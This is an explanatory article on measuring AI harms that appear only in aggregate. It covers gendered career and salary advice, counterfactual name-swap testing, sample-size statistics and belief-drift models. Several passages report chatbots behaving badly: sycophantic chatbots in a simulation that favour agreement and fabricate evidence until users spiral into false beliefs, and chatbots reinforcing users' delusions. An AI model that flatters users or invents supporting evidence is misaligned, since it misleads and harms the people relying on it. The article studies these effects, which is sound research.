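# Measuring AI harms that appear only across many or repeated interactions

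## What it means for a harm to appear only in aggregate

Aggregate harms of AI systems appear only across many outputs, or across many interactions with the same person. Examples are repeated exposure to stereotypes, writing and ideas becoming more alike, slightly worse answers for some groups of users, and gradual changes in what users believe. Most safety testing of language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) judges answers one at a time, so researchers have had to use other methods to look for aggregate harms. Many of these methods come from psychology and from economists' studies of discrimination.

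Suppose Emily and Greg have the same job, experience and qualifications, and each asks a chatbot what to negotiate for in a new position. Emily's list has remote work and parental leave near the top, while Greg's has stock options and relocation support. Both lists are reasonable, and neither person sees the other's.

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) reports this comparison on a large scale. In the larger of two studies, the researchers sent 80,000 queries to four models, keeping the candidate's record the same and signalling gender only through first names and matching pronouns. Each model suggested a target salary and ranked 25 negotiable terms. The models ranked remote or hybrid work (odds ratio 2.32, where 1 means no difference) and parental leave (2.26) higher for women, and stock options (0.61) and relocation assistance (0.63) higher for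 men. All four also suggested higher salaries to men, by $1,594 to $15,915 depending on the model. The paper describes the advice as "individually plausible yet systematically different". An employer who treated staff this way would usually hold records that reveal the pattern, but a chatbot user has nothing to compare their advice with.

Whether the pattern is a harm is debatable. Women may on average care more about flexible work, in which case the models are predicting preferences correctly. Born and colleagues answer that these users had stated no preferences, and that applying a group average to them is statistical discrimination even when the average is right. This is persuasive as a point about fairness, but it leaves open whether anyone ends up worse off, because the study measured the advice and not what users did with it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021)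 had already warned that career-advice systems might recommend lower-paying careers to marginalised groups.

### Why a single answer shows so little

A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and then, in most products, drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The same request therefore gets different answers, and a model can be biased in how often it gives each one. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a user requested simple projects "for ece", ChatGPT took "ece" to mean early childhood education about half the time if the user's name was Ashley and about 5% of the time if it was Anthony. The rest of the time, it took "ece" to mean electrical and computer engineering. Either reading is reasonable, so an observer could learn almost nothing about the bias from one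 answer to Ashley.

Even a matched pair of answers can mislead. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work history, education and skills. GPT-4o-mini, in the role of a recruiter, estimated salaries $899 higher on average for the male versions. But the standardized effect in the paper implies that this gap varied between résumés with a standard deviation of roughly $3,000, so a single résumé could easily point the other way. Job suggestions were noisy too: in a small check on eight résumés, two answers to an identical prompt differed about as much as answers to the male and female versions did. (The versions also differed in descriptive wording, and a follow-up experiment found no significant effect of name and pronouns alone for GPT-4o-mini as recruiter.)

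Per-output evaluation tests a model by judging each answer separately. The tester collects answers to a set of requests, checks each one against a policy, and reports the share that pass. Reading answers by hand is slow, so developers use model graders, which are language models instructed to label other models' answers. OpenAI scored GPT-5 this way. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the primary metric for challenging prompts is still the share of responses that do not violate the company's safety policies.

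A little notation makes the gap clear. Let h(y) be 1 if the grader rejects answer y and 0 otherwise. The failure rate over n answers is the average of h(y₁), …, h(yₙ). If every answer is acceptable, this average is zero whether n is a hundred or a hundred million. The pattern in the career advice sits in a different quantity, for example:

D = (share of women's lists with parental leave in the top five) − (share of men's lists with parental leave in the top five)

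Putting parental leave in the top five is not a fault, so a grader that reads one list at a time has no reason to record it. Finer scoring does not help much. *SHARP* (2026), a benchmark of social harm, reports average severity and severity in the worst cases, but derives both from scores for individual responses.

Longer test conversations partly address this problem. The OpenAI card includes cases in which a user's harmful intent is clear only from the whole exchange. The whole conversation is then graded, but each one still passes or fails on its own. Developers do run some tests that compare responses. Anthropic checks political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, where each pair asks for the same thing from opposite political perspectives.

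### Instance harm and distributional harm

The vocabulary for this problem comes largely from *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper on benchmark design. It defines an instance harm as "a single LM output or interaction which is harmful by itself", such as a slur. A distributional harm consists of outputs or interactions that are harmful in aggregate. The paper gives the example of "he was a doctor". The sentence is harmless by itself, but a model may be doing harm if it makes doctors male more often than any other gender when the context leaves gender open.

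Harms that appear in a single output call for a different target from harms that appear only in aggregate. A developer can try to bring the number of slurs down to zero. A sentence about a male doctor isn't harmful by itself, so the metric has to compare groups, and somebody has to decide which split would be right: equal shares, the real shares in the profession, or something else. Much of the disagreement about measured bias is about which split to use as the baseline.

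Rauh and colleagues classified 17 benchmarks, of which 13 measured distributional harm and four measured instance harm. They did not count the reader as the person harmed in any of the 13. Those benchmarks dealt with the people a text describes or the dialect it is written in, and none measured how a long run of acceptable text affects the person reading it.

### Across many people, or along one person's history

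Outputs can add up across many people at a given time, as in the career advice example, or across one person's repeated interactions with a system. The definition of distributional harm fits the first case better, because Rauh and colleagues refer to many independent outputs. The answers one person receives over months are not independent, because an early answer affects the next question and a system with memory may carry an assumption from one session into another.

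*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the hypothetical case of a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, however, the assistant may keep confirming the same account until the user finds it harder to consider alternatives. The case shows why the order and repetition of replies matter here, as they would not in a set of unrelated answers. It also shows why counting replies is not enough to measure the harm, since a later reply can undo the effect of earlier ones.

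Four harms recur in the research, and they fall differently on the two directions.

- Stereotype exposure is repeated contact with the same association between a group and a trait or role.
- Homogenization means that the outputs or ideas of many people become more alike than they would otherwise be.
- A quality disparity is a systematic difference between groups of users in how accurate or useful their answers are. It is close to what Rauh and colleagues discuss under "capability fairness".
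- Belief drift is a gradual change in a user's beliefs or attitudes over repeated interactions.

| Harm | Where it adds up | Unit of measurement | Comparison that would show harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype exposure | Across people and along one person's history | Share of outputs with the association; number of such outputs one person has met | The share against a stated baseline; attitudes after more exposure against attitudes after less |
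| Homogenization | Across people | A set of texts or ideas | Similarity within a set that people made with AI against a set that they made without it, for the same task |
| Quality disparity | Across people | Average accuracy or usefulness for a group | The same requests from users of different groups |
| Belief drift | Along one person's history | One person's change between two measurements | Change among users against change over the same period in a similar group with different or no AI use |

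Researchers usually measure stereotypes and differences in quality with counterfactual pairs, which are two answers to the same request where only one detail about the user, such as the name, has been changed. Such a pair can't be built for homogenization, because homogenization is similarity across a set of texts. AI help may even benefit each writer while making the whole set less varied.

Harm needs to be defined most carefully for belief drift. People often ask for advice because they want to change their minds, and Li and colleagues point out that a useful assistant may make someone more confident or less lonely. A measured change is evidence of harm only if researchers have specified an adverse outcome, preferably before looking at the data.

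### Rare harms and diffuse harms

A test can miss a harm for two different reasons. The harm may be rare, so that it is plainly visible in a single output but only a large sample will contain one. Or it may be diffuse, so that each output is acceptable when judged alone and the harm appears only in aggregate.

Harassment is an example of a rare harm. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, before any safeguards outside the model. The prevalence of violations, or the share of outputs that contain one, would then be about 466 in a million. A random sample of a thousand outputs would contain no violations about six times in ten. But anyone who saw a violation could recognise it from that one output and show it to others.

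Testers can also look for such answers by using deliberately difficult conversations. This method is effective at finding bad answers but doesn't reliably show how common they are. OpenAI built its benchmark for GPT-6 Astra this way, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

The harm in the career advice is diffuse, so a reviewer could read all 80,000 responses one by one and reject none of them. Collecting more data makes the estimate of a difference across responses more precise, but it won't turn up a response that is harmful on its own. For the same reason, a filter that blocks bad outputs wouldn't prevent the harm.

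A diffuse harm can be rare. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that differences due to a user's name reflected a harmful stereotype in around 0.1% of cases. Many of these cases become visible only when someone compares two users' answers.

The distinction also applies to alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. A diffuse alignment failure is a departure from intended behaviour spread over many outputs, none of which a reviewer would flag alone. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the paper on DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow, gives an early example. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, such as the claim that women make poor scientists. A model can follow that rule in every answer and still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists.

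The same paper notes that reducing instance harms such as toxicity can make distributional harms worse. Rauh and colleagues describe one way this could happen. If developers label every training document that contains a reclaimed slur as harmful, the model is likely to get worse at the language of the group that reclaimed it. So an improving score on per-output tests is not, by itself, even weak evidence that the aggregate pattern is improving.

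### Why some measurements have to be taken on people

Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, argue that examining what models write is not enough for some harms. Representational harms come from how a system portrays a group, rather than from denying someone a job or a loan. In their informal survey of the literature, all but one of the definitions referred to observable behaviour, such as demeaning language or discrimination. They think this behaviour is a symptom, and that the harm lies in changes to how people think and feel, such as changes in the options they consider, their stress or their self-esteem. Counting biased outputs cannot show whether those changes took place.

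The paper's example is a conversation in which ChatGPT lists famous soccer players and names only men. The answer is informative and does not deny anyone anything. To find out whether a girl who reads it becomes less inclined to pursue the sport, researchers would have to study her. Psychologists already have questionnaires for related matters, including a four-item scale of perceived competence. The paper is a plan for measurement. No users were given these questionnaires, and the harms listed for the soccer conversation are possibilities.

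They also argue that individuals and groups need separate measures. A tiny drop in one person's likelihood of applying for a job may not warrant action, but the same drop across a whole group could change who gets hired. One person may also be badly discouraged without noticeably changing the group average.

Measuring people is also difficult. Surveys after every conversation would annoy users and over-represent those willing to answer. Some effects might take years to appear and would then be very hard to trace to particular conversations. Chien and Danks therefore expect that researchers will often have to infer changes in thought from behaviour, treating it as indirect evidence.

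Each available study design has a limitation. A randomized trial assigns people by chance to different conditions, such as two styles of chatbot, so if the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the condition is probably the cause. A panel, which measures the same people at two or more points in time, can follow ordinary use for longer than a trial can, but people who use a chatbot heavily may have differed from the others to begin with.

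One study can contain both experimental and correlational evidence. Li and colleagues cite a four-week trial of chatbot use in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Because the trial did not randomize the amount of use, the second finding does not establish that heavier use caused the worse outcomes.

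Deployment logs, the stored records of real users' conversations with a released system, are far larger than any trial and show how people use the system outside the artificial conditions of a laboratory. For its 2024 fairness study, OpenAI had GPT-4o analyse real ChatGPT transcripts and report only the trends, which kept the chats private. But logs don't record what a user believed before the conversation, what other advice the user was getting, or what happened afterward.

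## How small effects add up and how large a sample must be to show them

Suppose a chatbot gives a certain kind of bad answer in 0.1% of conversations, and someone has ten conversations with it a day. That makes 3,650 conversations a year, so this person should expect about 3.7 bad answers. The chance of meeting at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3650 ≈ 0.974,

or about 97%. For someone who has one conversation a day, it is about 31%.

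Both figures are calculated as if every conversation carried the same risk, which is unlikely. Suppose one user in ten asks the kind of question that triggers the bad answer and gets it in 1% of conversations, while everyone else never gets it. The overall prevalence is still 0.1%, but the affected users each get about 37 bad answers a year. Prevalence alone therefore doesn't show whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in a small group of users.

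A diffuse harm appears as a difference from a baseline that grows with exposure, and no single answer is bad in itself. If a model makes a doctor male in 60% of its stories when the prompt doesn't specify gender, and the chosen baseline is 50%, ten stories contain one extra male doctor on average, while chance moves the count by about 1.5 either way. A thousand stories contain 100 extra on average, and chance moves the count by only about 15. The excess grows in proportion to the number of stories, while the random variation grows with the square root of that number.

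### What a clean test rules out

Testers often find no bad answers. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reporting operations without a death or complication.

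A tester who finds no bad answers in 1,000 tests still can't rule out a rate near 0.3%. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would produce about 300,000 bad answers daily. To rule out rates above one in a million, the tester would need three million answers with no bad ones, so some researchers instead extrapolate to very low rates from smaller samples.

The 300,000 is an upper limit and shouldn't be used as a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in further predictions or decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such limits.

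The rule also assumes that the tester would recognise a bad answer. A model grader that catches only 80% of them raises the limit from 3/n to 3.75/n. A clean run of any length provides no limit for a diffuse harm, because no single answer is recognisably bad.

### Comparing two groups

To find a diffuse harm, researchers usually compare how often something happens in two groups of answers. Let the true shares be p₁ and p₂, with n answers from each group. Each observed share varies around its true value with variance p(1 − p)/n. The variances of independent samples add, so the standard error of the difference (its typical random error) is

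SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

A test at the usual 5% level counts a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, random error would push the observed one below the line about half the time. Researchers usually want 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. For that, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.80 in all. Setting the difference equal to 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

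n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Distinguishing a 0.1% share of bad answers from a 0.2% share takes about 23,500 answers per group. Although one rate is double the other, the groups must be this large because they would contain only about 24 and 47 bad answers. With 1,000 answers per group, the expected counts would be one and two.

| True shares in the two groups | Answers needed per group |
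|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.1% and 0.11% | 1.65 million |
| 50% and 55% | 1,600 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 |

Halving the difference a study must detect roughly quadruples the sample it needs. Testing many outcomes also requires a larger sample. A researcher who compares 25 negotiable terms, as Born and colleagues did for career advice, should expect about one false alarm at the 5% significance level even if the model treats men and women identically. Dividing the 5% threshold by 25 keeps false alarms rare but roughly doubles the sample needed.

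Counterfactual pairs can require a far smaller sample, because both answers in a pair respond to the same request and the effects of that request's peculiarities largely cancel out. The number of pairs needed is 7.85 × (s/δ)², where δ is the average gap and s is its standard deviation, which measures how much the gap varies from pair to pair. In the résumé experiment by Keita and colleagues, the average salary gap was $899 and the standard deviation was roughly $3,000, so about 90 pairs would have been enough to detect the gap.

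### Many messages from the same user

These formulas treat every answer as a separate draw. In conversation logs, one user's messages resemble each other in topic and style. Statisticians describe the resemblance with a number r, the share of all the variation that lies between users. If each user contributes m messages, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent messages by a factor called the design effect:

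design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

The variance of a sum of m messages contains m variances plus m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to r times a variance. If the messages were independent, the covariances would be zero and only the m variances would remain. Dividing the first total by the second gives the factor 1 + (m − 1)r.

With 50 messages per user and an r of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, which raises the required sample from 23,500 answers per group to about 81,000. Collecting more messages from the same people soon stops helping, because one user's messages never provide more information than 1/r independent messages would, which is 20 in this example.

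*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had delusional episodes while using chatbots. If r were 0.05, those messages would give about as much information on the average rate of delusional statements as 380 independent ones. The researchers partly allowed for this by letting the strength of each influence in their model differ between participants. The problem also affects tests without users. If a tester draws 100 answers to each of 235 prompts, the 23,500 answers give less information than 23,500 independent ones would, because answers to the same prompt are alike.

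### Small shifts in a whole population

A small effect can matter when it reaches everyone. In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that what makes one person fall ill and not another may differ from what determines how common the illness is in a population. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, illustrates this with smoking. If everyone had smoked the same amount, comparing individuals would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Researchers would have to find a population that smoked less to compare with.

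Widely used chatbots could create a similar problem. If nearly everyone gets advice with the same slant, researchers will learn little by comparing users with one another, and will need data from people without access or from before the release.

Rose also pointed out that many people at a small risk can produce more cases than a few people at a high risk. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk of having a child with Down's syndrome, but they had about half of the affected babies because there were so many of them.

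The same arithmetic applies to attitudes. Suppose scores on some attitude follow a normal curve, and trouble starts two standard deviations above the average. About 2.3% of people are beyond that point. If everyone moves up by 0.1 standard deviations, a shift few would notice in themselves, the share beyond that point rises to 2.9%. That is an increase of about a quarter, or some 600,000 more people among 100 million users.

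This assumes everyone moves by the same amount. The average would rise just as much if one person in ten moved by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't move, but then about 3.6% would be beyond the line. A study that reports only the average can't show which of these happened.

Measuring the average nevertheless requires a smaller sample. Detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 people per group, while detecting the change from 2.3% to 2.9% by counting cases takes about 11,000.

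### Small advantages in repeated promotions

Small differences can also grow when an organisation selects on them repeatedly. Martell, Lane and Emrich simulated this in 1996 with an imaginary company of eight levels that promoted its best-rated employees. A small bias in performance ratings left far fewer women than men at the top. The company fills each level from people who came through the earlier rounds of promotion, so the advantages multiply. Suppose, for simplicity, that equal numbers of men and women start at the bottom and a man is 1.1 times as likely as a woman to win each promotion. After seven promotions he is about 1.95 times as likely to have reached the top, and women hold 34% of the top jobs.

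*Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) varied company size and found more women in the upper levels of small companies, where fewer promotions separate the bottom from the top. Of the explanations tested, a bonus for men in the ratings had the strongest effect. Neither career delays nor higher attrition among women produced strong differences on its own.

The result depends on conditions that are hard to meet. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the 1996 simulation and found that the male advantage took decades of typical promotion cycles to develop. It also required the gap in average ratings to stay constant and few people to leave, and at random. When leaving depended more on performance, the bias had less effect.

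The same caution applies to the salary advice that Born and colleagues studied. The smallest gap they found, $1,594, would compound over a career only if each salary became the starting point for the next negotiation.

### Effects that fade and effects that build up

Belief drift needs a different calculation, because people forget and change their minds back. Let b(t) be how far a belief has moved after t sessions with a chatbot. Each session adds a push d, and a fraction k of the accumulated change fades before the next one:

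b(t + 1) = (1 − k) b(t) + d.

If the change starts at zero, then after t sessions it is b(t) = (d/k) × [1 − (1 − k)^t]. The part in brackets approaches 1 as t grows, so the change levels off at d/k, where each session adds as much as fades. If nothing fades, k is zero and b(t) = d × t, which grows without limit.

Suppose an experiment finds that one session moves people by 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. If these effects added up without fading, a year of daily sessions would move people by 73 points. But if a tenth of the accumulated change fades between sessions, the total never exceeds 2 points. A one-session experiment with no follow-up can estimate the effect of a session but not how quickly it fades. To estimate the rate of fading, researchers must measure the same people repeatedly, as they do in trials and panels.

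Differences in k can reverse the order of two effects. In a one-session experiment, a push of 0.5 points would look ten times as large as a push of 0.05 points. But if the larger push is repeated every session and half of the effect fades between sessions, it levels off at 1 point, while a repeated push of 0.05 points that fades by only 0.5% between sessions adds up to 8.4 points after a year and is still growing.

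The push may also change over time. As people get used to a message, d may shrink. An agreeable chatbot might instead push harder the more strongly a user believes something. If the push is g times the current belief, the equation becomes b(t + 1) = (1 − k + g) b(t). The belief fades if g is smaller than k, and if g is larger, it grows until it reaches the end of the scale.

Mehta and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model of this kind to their 19 users' chats. In the model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will do so too, and this influence fades with each turn. The half-life was 0.81 turns for the chatbot's influence on the user, 0.46 for the user's influence on the chatbot, and 2.5 for the chatbot's influence on its own later messages. With these half-lives, an unbroken run of delusional chatbot messages would build up to about 1.7 times the effect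 of a single message on the user, and about 4.2 times on the chatbot's own next message. If such messages came far apart, their effects would hardly add up.

A version of the model in which chatbots had no influence on users fitted the data clearly worse. This supports a feedback loop but doesn't prove one, because something outside the chat could have affected both sides. The participants' experiences were also unusually severe. A half-life counted in turns doesn't show how much fades overnight. A language model assigned the labels with moderate accuracy, and they describe what people wrote, which may overstate or understate what they believed.

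### Formal models of belief spirals

Can an agreeable chatbot lead even a careful reasoner astray? Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round:

- The user states an opinion, choosing it at random according to her current belief.
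- The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with a probability of 60%.
- An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot, one that favours agreement over accuracy, reports whatever best supports the stated opinion and makes it up if necessary.
- The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

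The user starts undecided, and each report multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. Once the reports supporting a false claim outnumber those against it by 12, she is more than 99% sure the claim is true, which the paper counts as a catastrophic spiral. With an impartial chatbot, bad luck alone would cause this in fewer than 0.8% of conversations.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Half of the users spiralled into the false belief when every reply was sycophantic, and the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when only a tenth of replies were. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals, so agreeing with the user added to the risk from false evidence.

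Two remedies reduced the risk but did not remove it. The first limited the chatbot to true evidence, but it could still select which truth to report. The second made users aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic. These users discounted what it told them, and very sycophantic chatbots misled them less often than moderately sycophantic ones because the pattern was easier to detect. Even with both remedies in place, the risk was above the baseline once a fifth of the replies were sycophantic.

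The word "cause" in the paper's title refers to causes inside the model. The researchers chose plausible parameter values but did not estimate them from users, so the rates are not predictions. The simulated user's only source of evidence is the chatbot. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) criticises this literature for omitting outside influences, which could weaken or strengthen a spiral.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyze a chatbot that responds to a user's stated hypothesis with examples that would be typical if it were true. The user treats the examples as independent evidence and becomes more and more certain of whatever they happened to guess. But averaged over all the hypotheses users might state and all the examples the chatbot might then produce, belief is exactly the same afterwards as before. If a thousand undecided people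 went through this, about half might end up sure of one answer and half sure of the other. A survey that compared average beliefs before and after would find no change, so researchers also need to measure how certain people are and how much their beliefs differ.

In a test of the idea, 557 people had three rounds to guess the rule behind number sequences such as 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. When the chatbot showed random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% of participants found it. With GPT-5.1 in its ordinary configuration, 5.9% did, and participants' confidence rose about as much as it did with a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses. This is good evidence for the mechanism in a five-minute puzzle, but it doesn't show whether the unearned confidence lasts or carries over to beliefs people care about.

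Other models have thresholds like the one between g and k. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI system and N − 1 users who all estimate the same quantity. The AI gives weight λ₁ to each user's belief, and each user gives weight λ₂ to the AI's. Users don't realise that the AI's answer already contains their own opinion, so they count it twice. Everyone approaches the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, but the group becomes certain of a false value if it is greater than 1. With 100 users, weights just over 0.1 cross the threshold.

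A system can have millions of users without crossing the threshold. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from users also work against crossing it.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a model in which sycophantic feedback, once it passes a critical level, amplifies a user's initial leaning. Beliefs can then settle in either of two stable states, one of them delusional. *Teacher Knows It Best* describes a model by Gallacher in which sycophancy responds to user satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral. If real systems have such thresholds, a short trial with mildly agreeable chatbots could find almost no effect and still be a poor guide to longer use or stronger agreement. None of these models establishes where the threshold would be for real people.

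### Whether effects this small matter

A sceptic can accept the arithmetic and still doubt that such small effects are worth attention. Friends, newspapers and advertisements influence people slightly every day, and much of that influence fades or cancels out. Very large samples also make trivial differences statistically significant. For example, with 39,200 answers per group, a study will usually detect a gap between 50% and 51%, even if the gap has no practical importance.

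One reply is that a factor can explain little of the variation in an outcome and still be a major cause of it. When an economist told Marmot that social position explains only a small part of the variation in people's health, Marmot agreed but pointed to lung cancer among British civil servants. Age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in lung cancer deaths, since most smokers do not die of the disease, yet 95% of the deaths were among smokers. But smoking greatly raises a smoker's risk, so the example doesn't show that a cause with a tiny effect on everyone matters.

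Another reply is that a small share of users can still be many people. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". This argument is convincing when the harm is a severe delusion, but much less so when each of the million loses almost nothing. For most diffuse harms, researchers don't yet know how much each person loses.

The sceptic's case is strongest for effects that fade quickly and leave few people near a point where something serious happens, and weak when effects last or feed into repeated selection. Whether a small harm matters also depends on how large the benefits are. Rose's example was a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although it caused only about one fatal complication per thousand people a year. Most people who took it had little to gain, so even that risk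 was too high. The risk was also hard to detect, because by the formula above, a study needs about 23,500 people in each group to distinguish a yearly death rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1%.

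## Sampling a model's answers to find stereotypes and unequal quality

Studies of people often have too few participants to detect a small difference, but a researcher can send a model as many requests as they can pay for and repeat the same request under another name. Economists have tested employers in a similar way. Eloundou and colleagues cite the best-known example, a 2004 study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applications with white-sounding names, such as Emily or Greg, had a 50% higher callback rate than those with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha or Jamal. An employer might notice the same application under two names, but a model in a new conversation has no record of the previous one.

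The method is called counterfactual sampling, and it has four steps:

1. Take a large set of requests that real people have made.
2. Put each request to the model as if it came from a user in one group, then as if it came from a user in another, changing only the name.
3. Draw answers for many requests and many names, because answers vary by chance and no single name represents a group.
4. Compare the two sets of answers, either pair by pair or by how often some feature occurs in each.

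### How OpenAI applied the method

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to study first-person fairness, meaning fairness toward the person using the chatbot. Most earlier research had looked at third-person fairness, such as how a model ranks job applicants or decides on loans. When the team mixed 18,900 decision-making prompts from an earlier study with the same number of real chat requests, a standard clustering algorithm separated the two sets almost perfectly, which supports studying the two kinds of fairness separately.

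ChatGPT can get a user's name from Memory, a feature that saves facts for later chats, or from Custom Instructions, a profile the user writes. At the time of the study, it had access to a name in about 15% of chats. The researchers could therefore replay a stored request with a different name in the same place.

The researchers used a language model to sort about 11.4 million real requests by task, and 30% fitted one of 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. Capping each task at 20,000 requests and removing duplicates left 1.1 million requests, all in English. For gender, they used 30 common American first names, each given almost entirely to girls or to boys. For race, they used 320 names associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white men and women. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview.

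The team replayed only the first message of each chat. A different first answer might have led the user to write a different second message, so nobody can replay a whole conversation under another name. The study therefore couldn't detect differences that develop over several turns.

### Why the reverse cases have to be subtracted

GPT-4o was the model grader. It read a request with two answers and judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. The researchers didn't tell it which answer had gone to which name. In an earlier version they did, and it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the groups, it often gave the swapped version the same label.

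Even when the names are hidden, chance differences between answers can look like stereotyping. Suppose a model reads the "ece" request as education half the time and as engineering the other half, whoever is asking. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get the education answer and the man the engineering answer, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the answers will be reversed. A researcher who counted only the first kind of pair would report a 25% rate of bias, even though the name had no effect.

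The researchers therefore subtract:

net stereotype rate = (share of pairs that match the stereotype) − (share of pairs that reverse it).

With only two possible answers, this has a simple meaning. Let a be the share of women's answers about education and b the share of men's. If the grader counts every education–engineering pair as a stereotype in one direction or the other, the net rate is

a(1 − b) − (1 − a)b = a − b.

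The ab terms cancel, so the net rate is the difference between the two shares. If the education share is about 50% for Ashley and about 5% for Anthony, matching pairs make up 47.5% of all pairs and reversed pairs 2.5%, for a net rate of 45%. In the actual results, reversed pairs were about a tenth as common as matching ones across the 66 tasks, so chance explained only a small part of what the grader flagged.

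Because of the subtraction, the net rate captures only stereotypes that depend on the user's name. If a model makes every doctor in its stories male, whoever the user is, the net rate is zero. Averaging over many requests can also hide opposite biases that cancel out, although the researchers rarely found requests where the model went against a stereotype.

### How often the stereotypes occurred

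On random English requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. The rate varied a lot by task and was highest on open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had a rate above 2% on story requests, while the other models were below 1% on every task. An overall average would have hidden this, because story requests are a small part of traffic.

Stereotyping rates were roughly twice as high when ChatGPT learned the name from Memory as when it learned it from Custom Instructions, although the same tasks had high rates in both cases. In a smaller test, the researchers stated the user's gender in the profile ("I'm a woman. I live in Canada.") and found less stereotyping than with names alone. A test that states the user's group may therefore underestimate the stereotyping that occurs when a model infers the group from a name. Of the profiles tested this way, which included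 religions and disabilities, the one for women produced by far the most stereotyping.

Racial stereotypes generally had lower ratings than gender stereotypes. Restaurant recommendations were an exception, since a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name.

The team also examined four of the models before reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards preferred answers. On 19 tasks, chosen partly because they showed bias, the finished models had rates roughly 3 to 12 times smaller. When asked "What is 44:4", the unfinished GPT-4o-mini gave Melissa an answer about a ratio of adults to infants and gave Anthony one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. This example suggests that some of the reduction may come from better answers, since a model that can answer correctly is less likely to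 base its answer on the user's name.

### Differences that only thousands of chats reveal

A pairwise grader can find only differences that it classifies as stereotypes. To look for other differences, Eloundou and colleagues showed GPT-4o seven requests at a time, each with two answers, and asked it to suggest features that distinguished one group's answers from the other's. They merged duplicates, had the model label every pair for each feature, and kept the features whose frequency differed significantly between the groups.

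The table gives some results for GPT-4o-mini. Each percentage is the share of pairs in which the grader chose that group's answer as having more of the feature, so 50% means no difference.

| Task | More common for female names | More common for male names |
|---|---|---|
| All chats | Simpler language (52.1%) | Additional aspects or context (51.4%) |
| Writing a story | Female pronouns for the main character (52.7%) | Slightly darker tone (51.8%) |
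| Career advice | More personable (52.1%) | More detailed (51.7%) |
| Company information | More concise (51.7%) | More formal (52.7%) |
| Debugging code | Simpler language (51.0%) | More technical (50.9%) |

No user could notice differences this small. A researcher would need about 4,500 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 52.1% from 50%, according to the sample-size calculation used for comparing groups.

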